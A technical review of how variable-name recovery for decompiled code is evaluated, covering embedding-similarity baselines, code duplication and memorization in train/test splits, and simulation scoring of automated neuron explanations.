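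loss = −(1/*K*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / τ) ]

where τ is a constant, here 0.05. The loss is small when each old name is closer to its own new name than to the other new names in the batch. Ordinary embeddings pull together names that occur in the same places. VarCLR pulls together names that programmers have actually exchanged, and pushes the rest apart.

The best version of VarCLR reached a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53 with the similarity ratings of Wainakh and colleagues. Most of the gain seems to come from the renamed variables and the training method rather than from a more powerful model, since a version that only averages the vectors of a name's parts reached 0.44 to 0.47. The result is encouraging because VarCLR was trained on names from C# and tested on names from JavaScript.

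VarCLR still places some names with opposite meanings close together. It ranks `maxText` third among the names closest to `minText`, after `minLengthText` and `minContent`. The training pairs are also noisy, because Chen and colleagues didn't filter out renamings that corrected a mistake. If a programmer changed a misleading `input` to `output`, that pair would train the model to treat the two names as interchangeable.

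Recent studies of name recovery use models other than VarCLR. Queyrut and colleagues use UniXcoder and DeBERTa, and *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model for comparing sentences. Wainakh and colleagues tested none of these models, so it is unclear how well they separate `rows` from `columns`.

### What a point of similarity is worth

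A cosine score is hard to interpret on its own, even if the embedding ranks all names correctly. Wainakh and colleagues point out that some embeddings spread names widely and others bunch them together, so a cosine of 0.3 can be high in one and low in another. They avoided the problem by comparing only ranks. A study that reports average cosines needs reference points for interpreting them.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* supplies them for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The study uses 25 textbook functions, which a language model has probably seen, and 20 functions written for the study, which the model can't have seen. The author compiled each function, decompiled it with Ghidra, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the output, mainly by replacing the placeholders with descriptive names. The score is the average cosine similarity between the refined names and the reference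 names, paired in order of declaration.

| What is compared with the reference names | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra's placeholders | 0.239 | 0.222 |
| Ghidra's placeholders, wrong functions | 0.229 | 0.212 |
| Refined names | 0.367 | 0.309 |
| Refined names, wrong functions | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Reference names of other functions | 0.306 | 0.311 |
| Acceptable synonyms | 0.428 | 0.435 |

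Two arbitrary names from real code have an average cosine of about 0.31, and even a placeholder such as `param_1` scores above 0.2. Synonyms that the author wrote by hand before seeing any output, such as `counter` for `count` and `total` for `sum`, average only 0.428 on the textbook functions, although a reviewer would accept any of them. Nearly all of the difference in score between a useless name and a good one therefore lies between about 0.2 and 0.45, on a scale that nominally runs up to 1.

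The synonym ceiling applies only to names that differ from the original. An exact match scores 1, so a tool with many exact matches can average well above 0.428. The ceiling is also less reliable for the new functions, where the author found synonyms for only 47% of the names.

### Why the chance line needs the tool's own names

The chance line is the score that a tool's names would get if they had nothing to do with the code. The study estimates it with a permutation test. It takes the names that the tool suggested for function *i* and scores them against the reference names of some other function *j*:

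score = average over *i* of cos(names suggested for *i*, reference names of *i*)

chance line = average over *i* of cos(names suggested for *i*, reference names of *j*), with *j* ≠ *i*

Repeating the second calculation 1,000 times with different random choices of *j* shows how much the result varies by chance. For the refined names of the new functions, 95% of the results fell between 0.223 and 0.253. The real score of 0.309 is well above this range, so the names fit their functions better than chance. This comparison doesn't show whether the model worked the names out from the code or remembered them from similar code, which the study examines by scrambling the input.

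The author at first set the chance line at 0.311, the score of reference names against the reference names of other functions. The refined names of the new functions scored 0.309, which looked no better than chance, and the author reached that conclusion in a released draft of the paper. The correct line is 0.237, which is 0.074 lower. On the textbook functions, the two lines differ by 0.049.

The two lines differ because programmers and language models favour different kinds of names. In the vowel-counting function, the programmer wrote `count`, `i` and `c` where the model wrote `vowelCount`, `index` and `currentChar`. Short conventional names have fairly similar vectors, whatever they refer to. The model's longer names have lower cosines with almost all names, even unrelated ones. Comparing reference names with other reference names therefore produces higher cosines partly because of the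 programmers' style, which doesn't raise the scores of the model's names. A fair chance line should keep the tool's vocabulary and change only which function the names are assigned to.

Using another model's chance line can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool called every variable `data`. Its names would score about the same against the right functions as against the wrong ones, so comparing it with its own chance line would correctly show that it had learned nothing. But if `data` were similar to many common names, the tool might score well above a wordier model's chance line.

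For the same reason, each model needs its own chance line. Given the same decompiled code, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash produced names that scored 0.392 on the textbook functions and 0.328 on the new ones, against chance lines of 0.255 and 0.223.

With a chance line and a ceiling, a score becomes easier to read:

share of the useful range = (score − chance line) / (synonym ceiling − chance line)

Claude Sonnet 5's share is 0.110/0.171 = 64% on the textbook functions and 0.072/0.198 = 36% on the new ones. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the synonyms are short, conventional names like the originals, and the model's longer names might score below the ceiling even if they were just as good. But a few exact matches can account for much of the margin. The study reports exact-match rates of 3 to 5% on the new functions. If 4% of the names score 1 instead of the 0.237 expected by chance,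 they alone add about 0.03 to the average, about two fifths of the 0.072 margin.

These figures come from 25 and 20 short functions, one compiler and one decompiler. The permutation test shows that the names fit these particular functions, but it can't show how large the margin would be on other code. The same calculation would be just as easy on a large collection, since it needs only the names a tool has already produced. Queyrut and colleagues have more than 58,000 methods for each obfuscator and could use it to measure how much of DeepSeek's 81.49 is above chance.

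### Scores from 0 to 100

Some papers stretch the cosine onto a more familiar scale. Bagade and colleagues convert it as follows:

partial match = 100 × (cosine + 1) / 2

They give all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as an example of the embedding they use, so it is probably the same one. If so, the reference points for textbook functions translate like this:

| | Cosine | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Refined names, wrong functions | 0.257 | 62.9 |
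| Unrelated reference names | 0.306 | 65.3 |
| Refined names, right functions | 0.367 | 68.4 |
| Acceptable synonyms | 0.428 | 71.4 |
| Identical names | 1 | 100 |

The conversion doesn't change how predictions rank, but it makes weak results look better than they are. A reader would probably assume that a name scoring 65 out of 100 is roughly right, but two unrelated names may get the same score. Good synonyms score only about six points higher than unrelated names.

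The best model of Bagade and colleagues, before they added a second model to reorder its suggestions, has a partial match of 82.03. Since 43.1% of its names were exact matches, and each of those scores about 100, the average for the remaining names is

(82.03 − 43.1) / 0.569 = 68.4

which corresponds to a cosine of 0.37. On the scale for textbook functions, that is about halfway between unrelated names and acceptable synonyms. Bagade and colleagues describe the model's errors as mostly near misses, and their examples do score highly, with 89 for `json` in place of `jsonValue` and about 93 for `module` in place of `_module`. But if the misses average 68, many others must score lower than that. After reordering, the same arithmetic gives an average of 71.3 for the misses, close to the level of synonyms.

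This comparison is only approximate, because the two collections differ. Bagade and colleagues took their functions from public C++ projects, with names as varied as `i`, `playerListUpdateTimer` and `_SC_GETPW_R_SIZE_MAX`. Unrelated names from these projects may well have a lower average cosine than unrelated names from a set of short textbook functions. Their model would also need its own chance line, which they could compute from their saved predictions.

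Bagade and colleagues' score of 37.4 for the untrained model is harder to explain. It would mean an average cosine of −0.25, far below what even unrelated names or placeholders reach in the other study. Perhaps they gave a score of 0 to answers from which they could extract no name, or didn't rescale this figure. In the first case, the jump from 37.4 to 82.03 would partly come from the trained model learning to answer in the required format, and the untrained model's exact match of 6.1% would also understate its ability to name variables.

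## Duplicated code in training and test sets

On any of these measures, a tool gets full credit for repeating a name it saw in training. Programmers copy a great deal of code, and the same library function can occur in thousands of programs. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the tool may have memorized the names. Its score then overstates how well it would name variables in unfamiliar code.

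### Three kinds of duplicates

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, classifies duplicates by where the copies are:

- In-train duplicates are copies within the training set. They lead a model to give some code too much weight.
- In-test duplicates are copies within the test set. They make the score count the same code several times.
- Cross-set duplicates are files that appear in both sets, so the model has already seen the answers.

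He also divides a measured score into an unbiased part and a part that comes from repetition. Suppose a data set has *N* files, of which *M* are distinct. The tool scores *f*(*x*ᵢ) on the distinct file *x*ᵢ, which occurs *c*ᵢ times. Then

measured score = (1 − *d*) × unbiased score + *d* × duplication bias

unbiased score = (1/*M*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)

duplication bias = (1/(*N* − *M*)) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − 1) *f*(*x*ᵢ)

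*d* = (*N* − *M*)/*N*

Here *d* is the share of files that are surplus copies, and the duplication bias is the average score on those copies. If a test set of ten files contains one file five times and five others once each, *d* = 4/10. A tool that gets every name right in the repeated file and 40% right in each of the others has an unbiased score of (1 + 5 × 0.4)/6 = 0.5 and a duplication bias of 1. Its measured score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

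Duplicates across the training and test sets raise the score even when the formula makes no correction. If a file occurs once in each set, the test set contains no surplus copy, so *d* is 0. But *f* for that file is too high, because the tool can reproduce names from its training data. Allamanis suggests weighting each file by 1/*c*ᵢ as an alternative to deleting duplicates. This stops a file repeated within the test set from counting several times, but a file that is also in the training set still counts once. Researchers therefore have to remove cross-set duplicates from the test set or report them separately.

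### Finding copies that aren't identical

Allamanis examined ten collections of code that other researchers had used for machine learning. Their creators had all taken steps to remove exact copies of files, but many copies differ slightly, for example in a comment or a version number. To find these near-duplicates, he adapted an existing tool as follows:

1. For each file, collect all identifiers (the names in the code) and literals (fixed values such as numbers and strings).
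2. Make two fingerprints of the file. One lists each item once, and the other also records how often it occurs.
3. Compare the fingerprints of every pair of files by Jaccard similarity, the measure also used for name parts.
4. Count two files as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the first fingerprint and above 0.7 for the second.
5. Group the duplicates. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same group.

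The method skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers. Allamanis inspected by hand 200 of the pairs it flagged as duplicates and found that all were real duplicates. He did not measure how many duplicates the method missed.

The share of surplus copies ranged from 4.7% in a small collection of Java projects to 68.7% in a collection of single Java methods, and was 20.7% in a widely used JavaScript collection. If a random 60% of the JavaScript files go into the training set, about 24% of the test files have a near-duplicate there.

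He then trained JSNice, one of the JavaScript renaming tools that Bavishi and colleagues compared, on a random split of this collection. It recovered 55.04% of names when the test set included duplicates of training files and 34.44% when it didn't. The duplicates therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent accuracy.

The drop is larger than the number of duplicate files would suggest. Even if JSNice named every variable in them correctly, they would have to contain at least

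(55.04 − 34.44)/(100 − 34.44) = 31%

of the variables in the test set, although they make up only about 24% of its files. The duplicates are therefore probably longer than average, as copies of popular libraries would be.

### Why names and large models gain most

Duplicates inflate scores for names more than scores for other parts of code. Allamanis trained a small language model to predict the next token in JavaScript files. Its accuracy on all tokens was 55.1% when the test set included duplicates of training files and 49.1% when it didn't, a relative drop of about 11%. On identifiers alone, accuracy fell by about half, from 17.7% to 8.6%.

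The difference arises because most names are rare. A model can learn from almost any file that a closing bracket follows an opening one, but a name like `ip_hdrlen` may appear in only one training file. If the test set contains a copy of that file, the model can reproduce a name it would otherwise have had little chance of guessing. String literals are similarly specific and show a similar effect. A different code-completion model predicted 43.89% of them correctly with cross-set duplicates and 25.62% without.

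Larger models also gain more from duplicates. When Allamanis lengthened the vectors in his language model, which let it store more, the gap between its scores with and without duplicates widened. He concludes that comparing models on duplicated data can be unfair to smaller ones, since a larger model may score higher by memorizing more of the test set.

Duplicates in the training set can also make a model worse. Most of the models that Allamanis tested did slightly better on new code if he removed duplicates before training, perhaps because they no longer used part of their capacity to store copies. JSNice was an exception, with accuracy on new files falling from 34.44% to 29.41% when duplicates were removed, possibly because it had less data to learn from.

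### Functions that DIRE had seen

Allamanis is also a co-author of the paper on DIRE, which takes up the problem for decompiled code. Lacomis and colleagues kept each binary within one set, which prevents names peculiar to one program from appearing in both training and testing. But two different binaries often contain the same library, so many functions still occurred in both sets. The researchers therefore reported exact match separately for test functions whose entire body also occurs in the training set and for those whose body doesn't:

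| Test functions | DIRE | Text of the code only | Syntax tree only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.3% | 72.9% | 64.6% |
| Body in training set | 85.5% | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Body not in training set | 35.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% |

The last two columns show versions of DIRE that use only one of its two sources of information. All three versions lose about 50 points on unseen functions.

The table also allows an estimate of how much of the test set DIRE had seen. If *s* is the share of scored variables that come from seen functions, then

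0.743 = 0.855*s* + 0.353(1 − *s*)

*s* = (0.743 − 0.353)/(0.855 − 0.353) = 0.78

So about 78% of the variables counted in the headline score come from functions that are also in DIRE's training set. The same calculation with character error rates gives 76%.

The 35.3% may itself be too high. A function counts as seen only if its whole body matches that of a training function, so one that differs by a single number counts as unseen.

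The same share of functions seen in training makes other results on this data hard to interpret. *Variable Name Recovery in Decompiled Binary Code* (2021), a preprint, reports an exact match of up to 84.15% for VarBERT. It used an existing collection of 164,632 binaries, the same number as in DIRE's collection. If VarBERT faced the same mixture and correctly named every variable in seen functions, it would need to name only about 29% of those in unseen functions correctly to reach 84.15%. The score therefore doesn't establish that VarBERT was better than DIRE on unseen functions.

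### The same tools on different collections

*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) introduced DIRTY, a successor to DIRE that predicts types as well as names. For this work, the researchers built a new collection from 75,656 binaries and again kept each binary's functions together. They trained both tools on both collections and measured exact match for names:

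| Collection | Functions | DIRE | DIRTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE's | All | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| DIRE's | Unseen | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| DIRTY's | All | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| DIRTY's | Unseen | 31.8% | 36.9% |

DIRE's overall score is 15 points lower on the new collection, but its score on unseen functions is only 2 points lower. The overall drop is therefore mostly due to the new test set having a smaller share of functions that DIRE had seen in training. DIRTY's scores for types imply that seen functions account for about 58% of the average on its own collection, compared with 78% for names on DIRE's.

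Duplicates also affect the comparison between the two tools. On DIRTY's dataset, DIRTY leads by 8.9 points overall but by only 5.1 on unseen functions, which would be expected if it memorized more of the training data. But on DIRE's dataset, DIRTY's lead is slightly larger on unseen functions, so memorization can't be its only advantage.

If names follow the same pattern as types, most of the gap between seen and unseen functions comes from DIRTY having seen the functions before, rather than from common functions being easier to name. DIRTY gets 89.9% of types right in seen functions and 56.4% in unseen ones. The results for types also include a baseline that doesn't learn from whole functions. It takes the types that the decompiler Hex-Rays infers and replaces each with the equivalent that programmers use most often. This baseline gets 39.0% right in seen functions and 36.4% in unseen ones,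 so the seen functions are hardly easier for it.

### VarCorpus

In *Len or index or count, anything but v1* (2024), Pal, Bajaj and colleagues criticised the headline scores of DIRE and DIRTY for counting test functions that were also in the training set. They built a new collection, VarCorpus, from C and C++ packages for Gentoo, a version of Linux, and removed duplicate functions. On the part of VarCorpus compiled without optimisation, VarBERT recovered 50.70% of names. The paper reports 38.00% and 35.94% for DIRE and DIRTY, but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system.

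But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, found that VarCorpus still contained many near-duplicates, because Pal and colleagues had removed only functions whose code was identical after standardisation. Only 46.8% of its functions had unique names, and 15,363 functions were called `allocate`. Two of these reserve a block of memory and stop the program if that fails, and the only difference is that one reserves ten more bytes. A tool trained on one and tested on the other is tested on nearly the same code it was trained on.

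Two functions can share a name without being copies. A third `allocate` works differently from these two and also sets the memory to zero. The 46.8% therefore suggests widespread duplication but doesn't measure it exactly.

Xu and colleagues cleaned VarCorpus in two steps. They first went through the binaries one at a time, keeping each only if at least 70% of its function names were new. This reduced VarCorpus from 1,995,847 functions to 895,004 and raised the share with unique names to 81.3%. They then compared each test function with the training functions, using a similarity score from 0 to 100 based on edit distance, and removed the test function if any score was above 90. The two near-identical `allocate` functions score 95 against each other, and each scores 58 against the third.

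The removed functions had been much easier to name. On a second collection, which Xu and colleagues built from GitHub projects in the same way as DIRTY's, VarBERT scored 50.8% on near-duplicates and 27.2% on the cleaned test set. These scores are precision over name parts, where parts with similar meanings also count as correct.

The results for their own tool, GenNm, agree with Allamanis's finding about larger models. They built versions of it on two language models, CodeGemma (2 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). On near-duplicates from the GitHub collection, the smaller version scored 59.7% and the larger one 72.3%. On a sample of the cleaned data, they scored 33.7% and 33.1%. The two language models differ in more than size, but the larger version did better only on the near-duplicates, where it could use what it had memorized.

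### Splitting by file, function, binary or project

Researchers can also reduce duplication between training and test sets by assigning whole projects to one set or the other. Assigning files or functions at random puts parts of the same program in both sets, and assigning whole binaries is less strict than assigning projects because two binaries from one project may share code. In one large Java collection that Allamanis examined, duplicates of training files made up 24.1% of the test files under a random split by file and 8.9% under a split by project. Some duplicates remain because programmers also copy code between projects.

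Splitting decompiled code by function can also leak the names of global variables from the training set into the test set. A decompiler often labels a global variable with its memory address, such as `qword_409abc`, and uses the same label in every function that refers to it. If a tool learns from a training function that this variable is called `message`, it can name the variable correctly in a test function from the same binary, even if the two functions have no code in common.

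Xu and colleagues compared three tools on VarCorpus under different splits. ReSym is an earlier tool that also uses a language model. The scores are again precision over name parts:

| Test functions | VarBERT | ReSym | GenNm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by function | 50.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Split by binary, all | 29.8% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| Split by binary, project in training | 32.5% | 34.2% | 44.7% |
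| Split by binary, project not in training | 20.9% | 23.5% | 29.5% |

All three tools lose about 20 points when no binary is divided between the training and test sets. They lose roughly another 10 when the project is also absent from the training set, although the researchers had already removed near-duplicates. A project's programmers probably use similar names even in code they haven't copied. The averages for the split by binary still depend mainly on projects that appear in the training set, which contribute about 77% of the test variables by the same calculation as for DIRE.

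The loss of memorised names explains only part of the drop between the first two rows. GenNm also uses the names predicted for neighbouring functions, which are better if those functions were in the training set. Xu and colleagues also ran the split by function on only 15% of the binaries.

The split can also change the measured gap between tools. According to Xu and colleagues, Pal and colleagues' 50.70% for VarBERT comes from a split by function, where VarBERT leads the two older tools by 12.7 and 14.8 points. Xu and colleagues put its lead at 4.5 points under a split by binary.

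### Do known functions belong in the test?

Lacomis and colleagues defend leaving duplicates in the test set. Analysts often examine binaries that contain open-source libraries, so a realistic test should contain them too. Pal and colleagues reply that analysts don't need a learned model for library code. They can already identify known functions with signatures (patterns that a program such as IDA Pro compares with the binary) and copy the names from those functions. On this view, a renaming tool is useful mainly for functions that nobody has catalogued.

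Analysts do meet familiar code, but it isn't always identical to the catalogued version. The developers of JSNice told Allamanis that users often submit code containing parts of different versions of common libraries. A tool that carries names over from one version to the next would save these users work, and the high scores on near-duplicates suggest that current tools can do this. But a simple search for similar code might do it just as well.

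Allamanis recommends comparing models with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the training function most similar to each test function and copies its names. If the baseline scores nearly as well as a trained model, the test may mostly measure memorization. Allamanis doesn't run this baseline, but in DIRE's test set, 78% of the scored variables are in functions that also occur in the training set. A lookup table that copied names from those functions could therefore score up to 78%, more than DIRE's 74.3%. It would score lower if programmers had given different names to the variables in identical code.

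Allamanis says researchers should ask what data the tool will have to work on before they choose a test set. He argues that tests of code completion should leave out duplicates, since a programmer who wants an existing passage will paste it rather than retype it. Duplicates do belong in the test when the task is recovering names in programs full of copied libraries. Xu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to projects. An analyst who has already studied a group of hackers may reasonably train a tool on the group's earlier programs, so a test on familiar projects is realistic for that analyst.

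This argument supports testing on known functions, but it doesn't support a single average, because the right proportion depends on the user. If a share *s* of the variables is in functions that DIRE has seen, its expected exact match is

0.855*s* + 0.353(1 − *s*)

This gives 60% for a program in which half the variables are in functions seen in training, and 40% for one in which a tenth are. The headline score of 74.3% applies only to users whose programs contain as much code seen in training as DIRE's test set does. Other users can work out their own figure if they have separate scores for seen and unseen functions.

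### Language models and unknown training data

All of these remedies require access to the training data, but researchers who build a tool on an existing language model usually control only the last stage of training. Pal and colleagues first trained VarBERT on 5.2 million source functions from Debian and then on decompiled functions from Gentoo. These two versions of Linux offer many of the same programs, so the first stage probably included the source code of some test functions, with the original names. Pal and colleagues describe overlap between the two stages as common and generally accepted. The near-duplicate filter of Xu and colleagues has the same limit, since it doesn't cover the public code on which CodeGemma and CodeLlama were originally trained.

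An outside tester usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. In an early trial described in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, a model correctly gave the name `n` to the parameter of a decompiled Fibonacci function. It would get the same score whether it worked out the name from the code or recognised one of the most common exercises in programming.

One solution is to test on new functions, as this study does in addition to using textbook functions. The author wrote the new functions after settling the analysis plan and kept them unpublished until the paper appeared. They have about as many statements, loops and variables as the textbook functions. However, new functions work only once, because later models may train on them after publication.

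Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Ghidra's placeholder names by an average of 0.144 in cosine similarity on the textbook functions and 0.077 on the new ones. We would expect this difference if the model remembered the textbook functions, but the two statistical tests chosen in advance gave p-values of about 0.08, so the author calls the result undecided. The author also wrote the new functions knowing the hypothesis and may have unintentionally picked harder names to guess.

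### Scrambling the placeholders

The study's main experiment tests whether a model needs the placeholders in its input. Ghidra's placeholders carry two kinds of information. They show which parts of the code refer to the same variable, and their prefixes often indicate its type or role. For example, `iVar1` is an integer and `param_1` is a parameter. The author gave the model three versions of each function:

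- The intact version is Ghidra's normal output.
- In the renamed version, the placeholders swap names consistently. A variable called `local_c` might become `param_1` everywhere, so the prefixes are misleading but the references still fit together.
- In the scrambled version, a random placeholder replaces each occurrence separately, so the references no longer fit together either.

In the function that counts vowels, the intact loop sets `local_c` to zero, uses it to find the next character and adds one to it. The scrambled loop sets `local_10` to zero, but its last step adds one to `FUN_00101169` and stores the result in `cVar1`. To check that the scrambling worked, the author counted pairs of occurrences that had originally referred to the same variable. Only 18.7% of these pairs still had matching names in the new functions, close to the 15.3% expected by chance.

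If the model relied on this information, its names should have become worse. The table shows how far their similarity to the reference names fell. A negative number means the similarity rose.

| Information removed | Claude, new functions | Gemini, new functions | Claude, textbook | Gemini, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 0.019 | 0.009 | −0.005 | −0.026 |
| References | −0.020 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.015 |
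| Both | −0.001 | 0.008 | −0.008 | −0.011 |

None of the twelve changes is distinguishable from zero. For Claude on the new functions, the 95% interval for the change from removing both kinds of information is −0.034 to 0.030. Claude did better with scrambled input on one new function, whose parameters the programmer had named `values` and `count`. It called them `arr` and `count` in the scrambled version, but left them as `param_1` and `param_2` in the intact one.

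The experiment could still have missed a fairly large effect. The author claims only that a contribution of 0.056 or more would probably have shown up. The final run had a tighter limit of 0.047, but repeating an earlier analysis with identical inputs had moved its limit from 0.039 to 0.056, so the author chose the more cautious figure. Claude's names for the new functions score 0.072 above their chance line, and more than half of that margin could depend on the placeholders without the experiment reliably detecting it. For Gemini, the limit is 0.053 and the margin is 0.105, so the result is somewhat more informative.

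A model that remembers a familiar function could name its variables despite the scrambling. The author acknowledges that a model could also infer the names from the rest of the code. Scrambling changes only the placeholders and leaves the arithmetic, comparisons, function calls, constants and loops in place. The scrambled vowel counter is still recognisably a loop that reads characters until the end of a string. A model could infer `count` because something increases by one, without knowing which placeholder stands for it.

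For the new functions, this second explanation seems more likely. The model can't have memorised them, and general naming habits alone wouldn't make its names fit the right functions better than the wrong ones. The model must have used information about each function, which in the scrambled version could come only from the operations and structure that survived. It may still have recognised a common pattern, such as a counting loop, from its earlier training. For the textbook functions, the experiment can't distinguish this from memory of the whole function. The author proposes a test that would change the operations and keep the placeholders, but has not run it.

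## Simulation scoring of explanations

To score their explanations of GPT-2's neurons, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 each explanation with some new text and had it predict how active the neuron was at every token. They called this simulating the neuron. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

### The 2023 procedure

Bills and colleagues explained and scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, as follows:

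1. They ran 60,000 random passages of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron, they picked the five passages with its highest activations.
2. They gave these passages to GPT-4, the explainer, as a list of tokens with the activation after each one. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-4 again, now as the scorer, together with five to ten new passages without activations. GPT-4 predicted a value from 0 to 10 for every token.
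4. They calibrated the predictions by fitting a straight line that converts them to the scale of the neuron's real activations.
5. They computed the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens.

The numbers in the first two steps come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Atkinson and Feucht instead give 50,000 passages and the top 20.

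In the third step, the scorer assigns a probability to each possible value, and the prediction is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.7 to the value 0 and 0.3 to the value 10, the prediction is 3. This only works if researchers can read the model's token probabilities. Lee and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as the scorer.

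They also tried simpler formats for the passages given to the explainer, since a list of tokens and activations takes up about four times as many tokens as the text alone. The most successful format gave the explainer the plain passage followed by a list of its most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it hardly changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. A low score can therefore result from a prompt that the explainer processes poorly, even if the neuron is easy to describe.

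### Correlation over pooled tokens

Let *a*ₛₜ be the real activation at token *t* of passage *s*, and *p*ₛₜ the predicted one. The score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (*a*ₛₜ − ā)(*p*ₛₜ − p̄) / √[ Σ (*a*ₛₜ − ā)² × Σ (*p*ₛₜ − p̄)² ]

where each sum runs over all tokens of all passages, and ā and p̄ are the averages over the same tokens. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

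Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that OpenAI's code pools the tokens in this way. Averaging a separate correlation for each passage would fail if the feature were never active in one of them, because the activations wouldn't vary and the denominator would be zero. Pooling avoids this problem, but it also rewards telling active passages from inactive ones, even if the scorer can't tell which tokens are active. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes this happening with a direction in a model's activity that stayed high throughout a passage. GPT-4's explanations were good enough to distinguish high-scoring passages from random ones, but not to explain the variation within them.

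The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. Suppose we replace every prediction *p* by α*p* + β, with α greater than zero. The average becomes αp̄ + β, so each difference from the average becomes

(α*p*ₛₜ + β) − (αp̄ + β) = α(*p*ₛₜ − p̄)

The constant β has disappeared. The numerator and denominator of *r* are both multiplied by α, because √α² = α for positive α, so the two factors cancel. A negative α would reverse the sign of *r*. A nonlinear change to the predictions usually affects the score, even if it keeps them in the same order. For real activations of 0, 1 and 2, predictions of 0, 1 and 2 score 1, but their squares, 0, 1 and 4, score 0.96.

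The calibration in step 4 therefore has no effect on the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards. But it helps in interpreting the score, because the calibrated predictions account for *r*² of the variance in the real activations. An explanation that scores 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variance, and one that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2%.

### "Stop" in eight tokens

We can use the text "Please don't stop at the next bus stop" to test two explanations of the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For simplicity, every word is one token and all values are 0 or 1.

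| | Please | don't | stop | at | the | next | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' anywhere" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct explanation predicts every token correctly and scores 1. For the broad explanation, the average activation is 1/8 and the average prediction is 2/8. The numerator of *r* is 1 − 8 × 1/8 × 2/8 = 0.75, and the two sums in the denominator are 0.875 and 1.5, so

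r = 0.75 / √(0.875 × 1.5) = 0.65

If the text ends in "bus station" instead, the only "stop" is the one after "don't", so both explanations make the same predictions and score 1. The broad explanation's score rises by 0.35 only because the text no longer contains a counterexample. Its score therefore depends on which passages the researchers sample.

### Random passages and top passages

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two ways Bills and colleagues sampled passages. Random-only scoring used five random passages, and top-and-random scoring used five random passages plus five in which the neuron was highly active.

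Random-only scoring better reflects how a neuron behaves on ordinary text, but most neurons are rarely very active, so a few random passages give a very noisy score. Suppose the earlier collection, in which the feature is active on ten of a hundred uses of "stop", has a million tokens. Five random passages of 64 tokens have only about a 0.3% chance of including any of those ten uses. If they include none, the feature is inactive throughout and has no score.

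Top-and-random scoring guarantees that the neuron is active in some of the scored passages. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues also used it because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short explanation can cover. A neuron's strongest activations may be responses to only one of these things, so the top passages give some idea of how well the method would work on units with a single meaning.

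But the guarantee applies only to active tokens. The five random passages have about a 3% chance of containing one of the ninety ordinary uses of "stop". The table compares scores on the whole collection with scores on a typical sample. In that sample, each top passage contains one "stop", which follows "don't" in three passages and "won't" in two, and the random passages contain none.

| Explanation | Whole collection | Five top and five random passages |
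|---|---|---|
| "stop" anywhere | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad explanation is by far the worst on the whole collection, but on the sample it ties with the correct one and beats the narrow one. Even if one random passage contained an ordinary "stop", the broad explanation would still score 0.91.

### Does simulation favour recall?

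EleutherAI uses the "stop" feature to argue that simulation scoring is biased toward recall, since a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. This is true of the sample above, but the formula isn't to blame. If predictions and activations are all 0 or 1, and inactive tokens greatly outnumber the rest, then

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

which treats the two equally. Over the whole collection, this gives √(0.10 × 1) = 0.32 for the broad explanation and √(1 × 0.60) = 0.77 for the narrow one. The bias comes from the passages. Five top passages are enough to expose many failures of recall, but five random ones rarely contain the near misses that would expose poor precision.

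High scores in the 2023 data also did not reliably indicate faithful explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited GPT-4's explanations by treating them as predictions about when neurons activate. It found the explanations far from faithful, even for the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4's own assessment had rated as well explained.

Top passages also measure recall incompletely, because they cover only the strongest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in an image classifier that is most active on snow and skiing, and less active on dog-like animals. The explanation "snow and skiing" would have perfect recall on the top images, although it misses the dogs.

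The weaker activations matter to the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in the classifier in turn and measured how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. These figures may differ for text. To cover the full range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng compute the correlation over all their held-out images.

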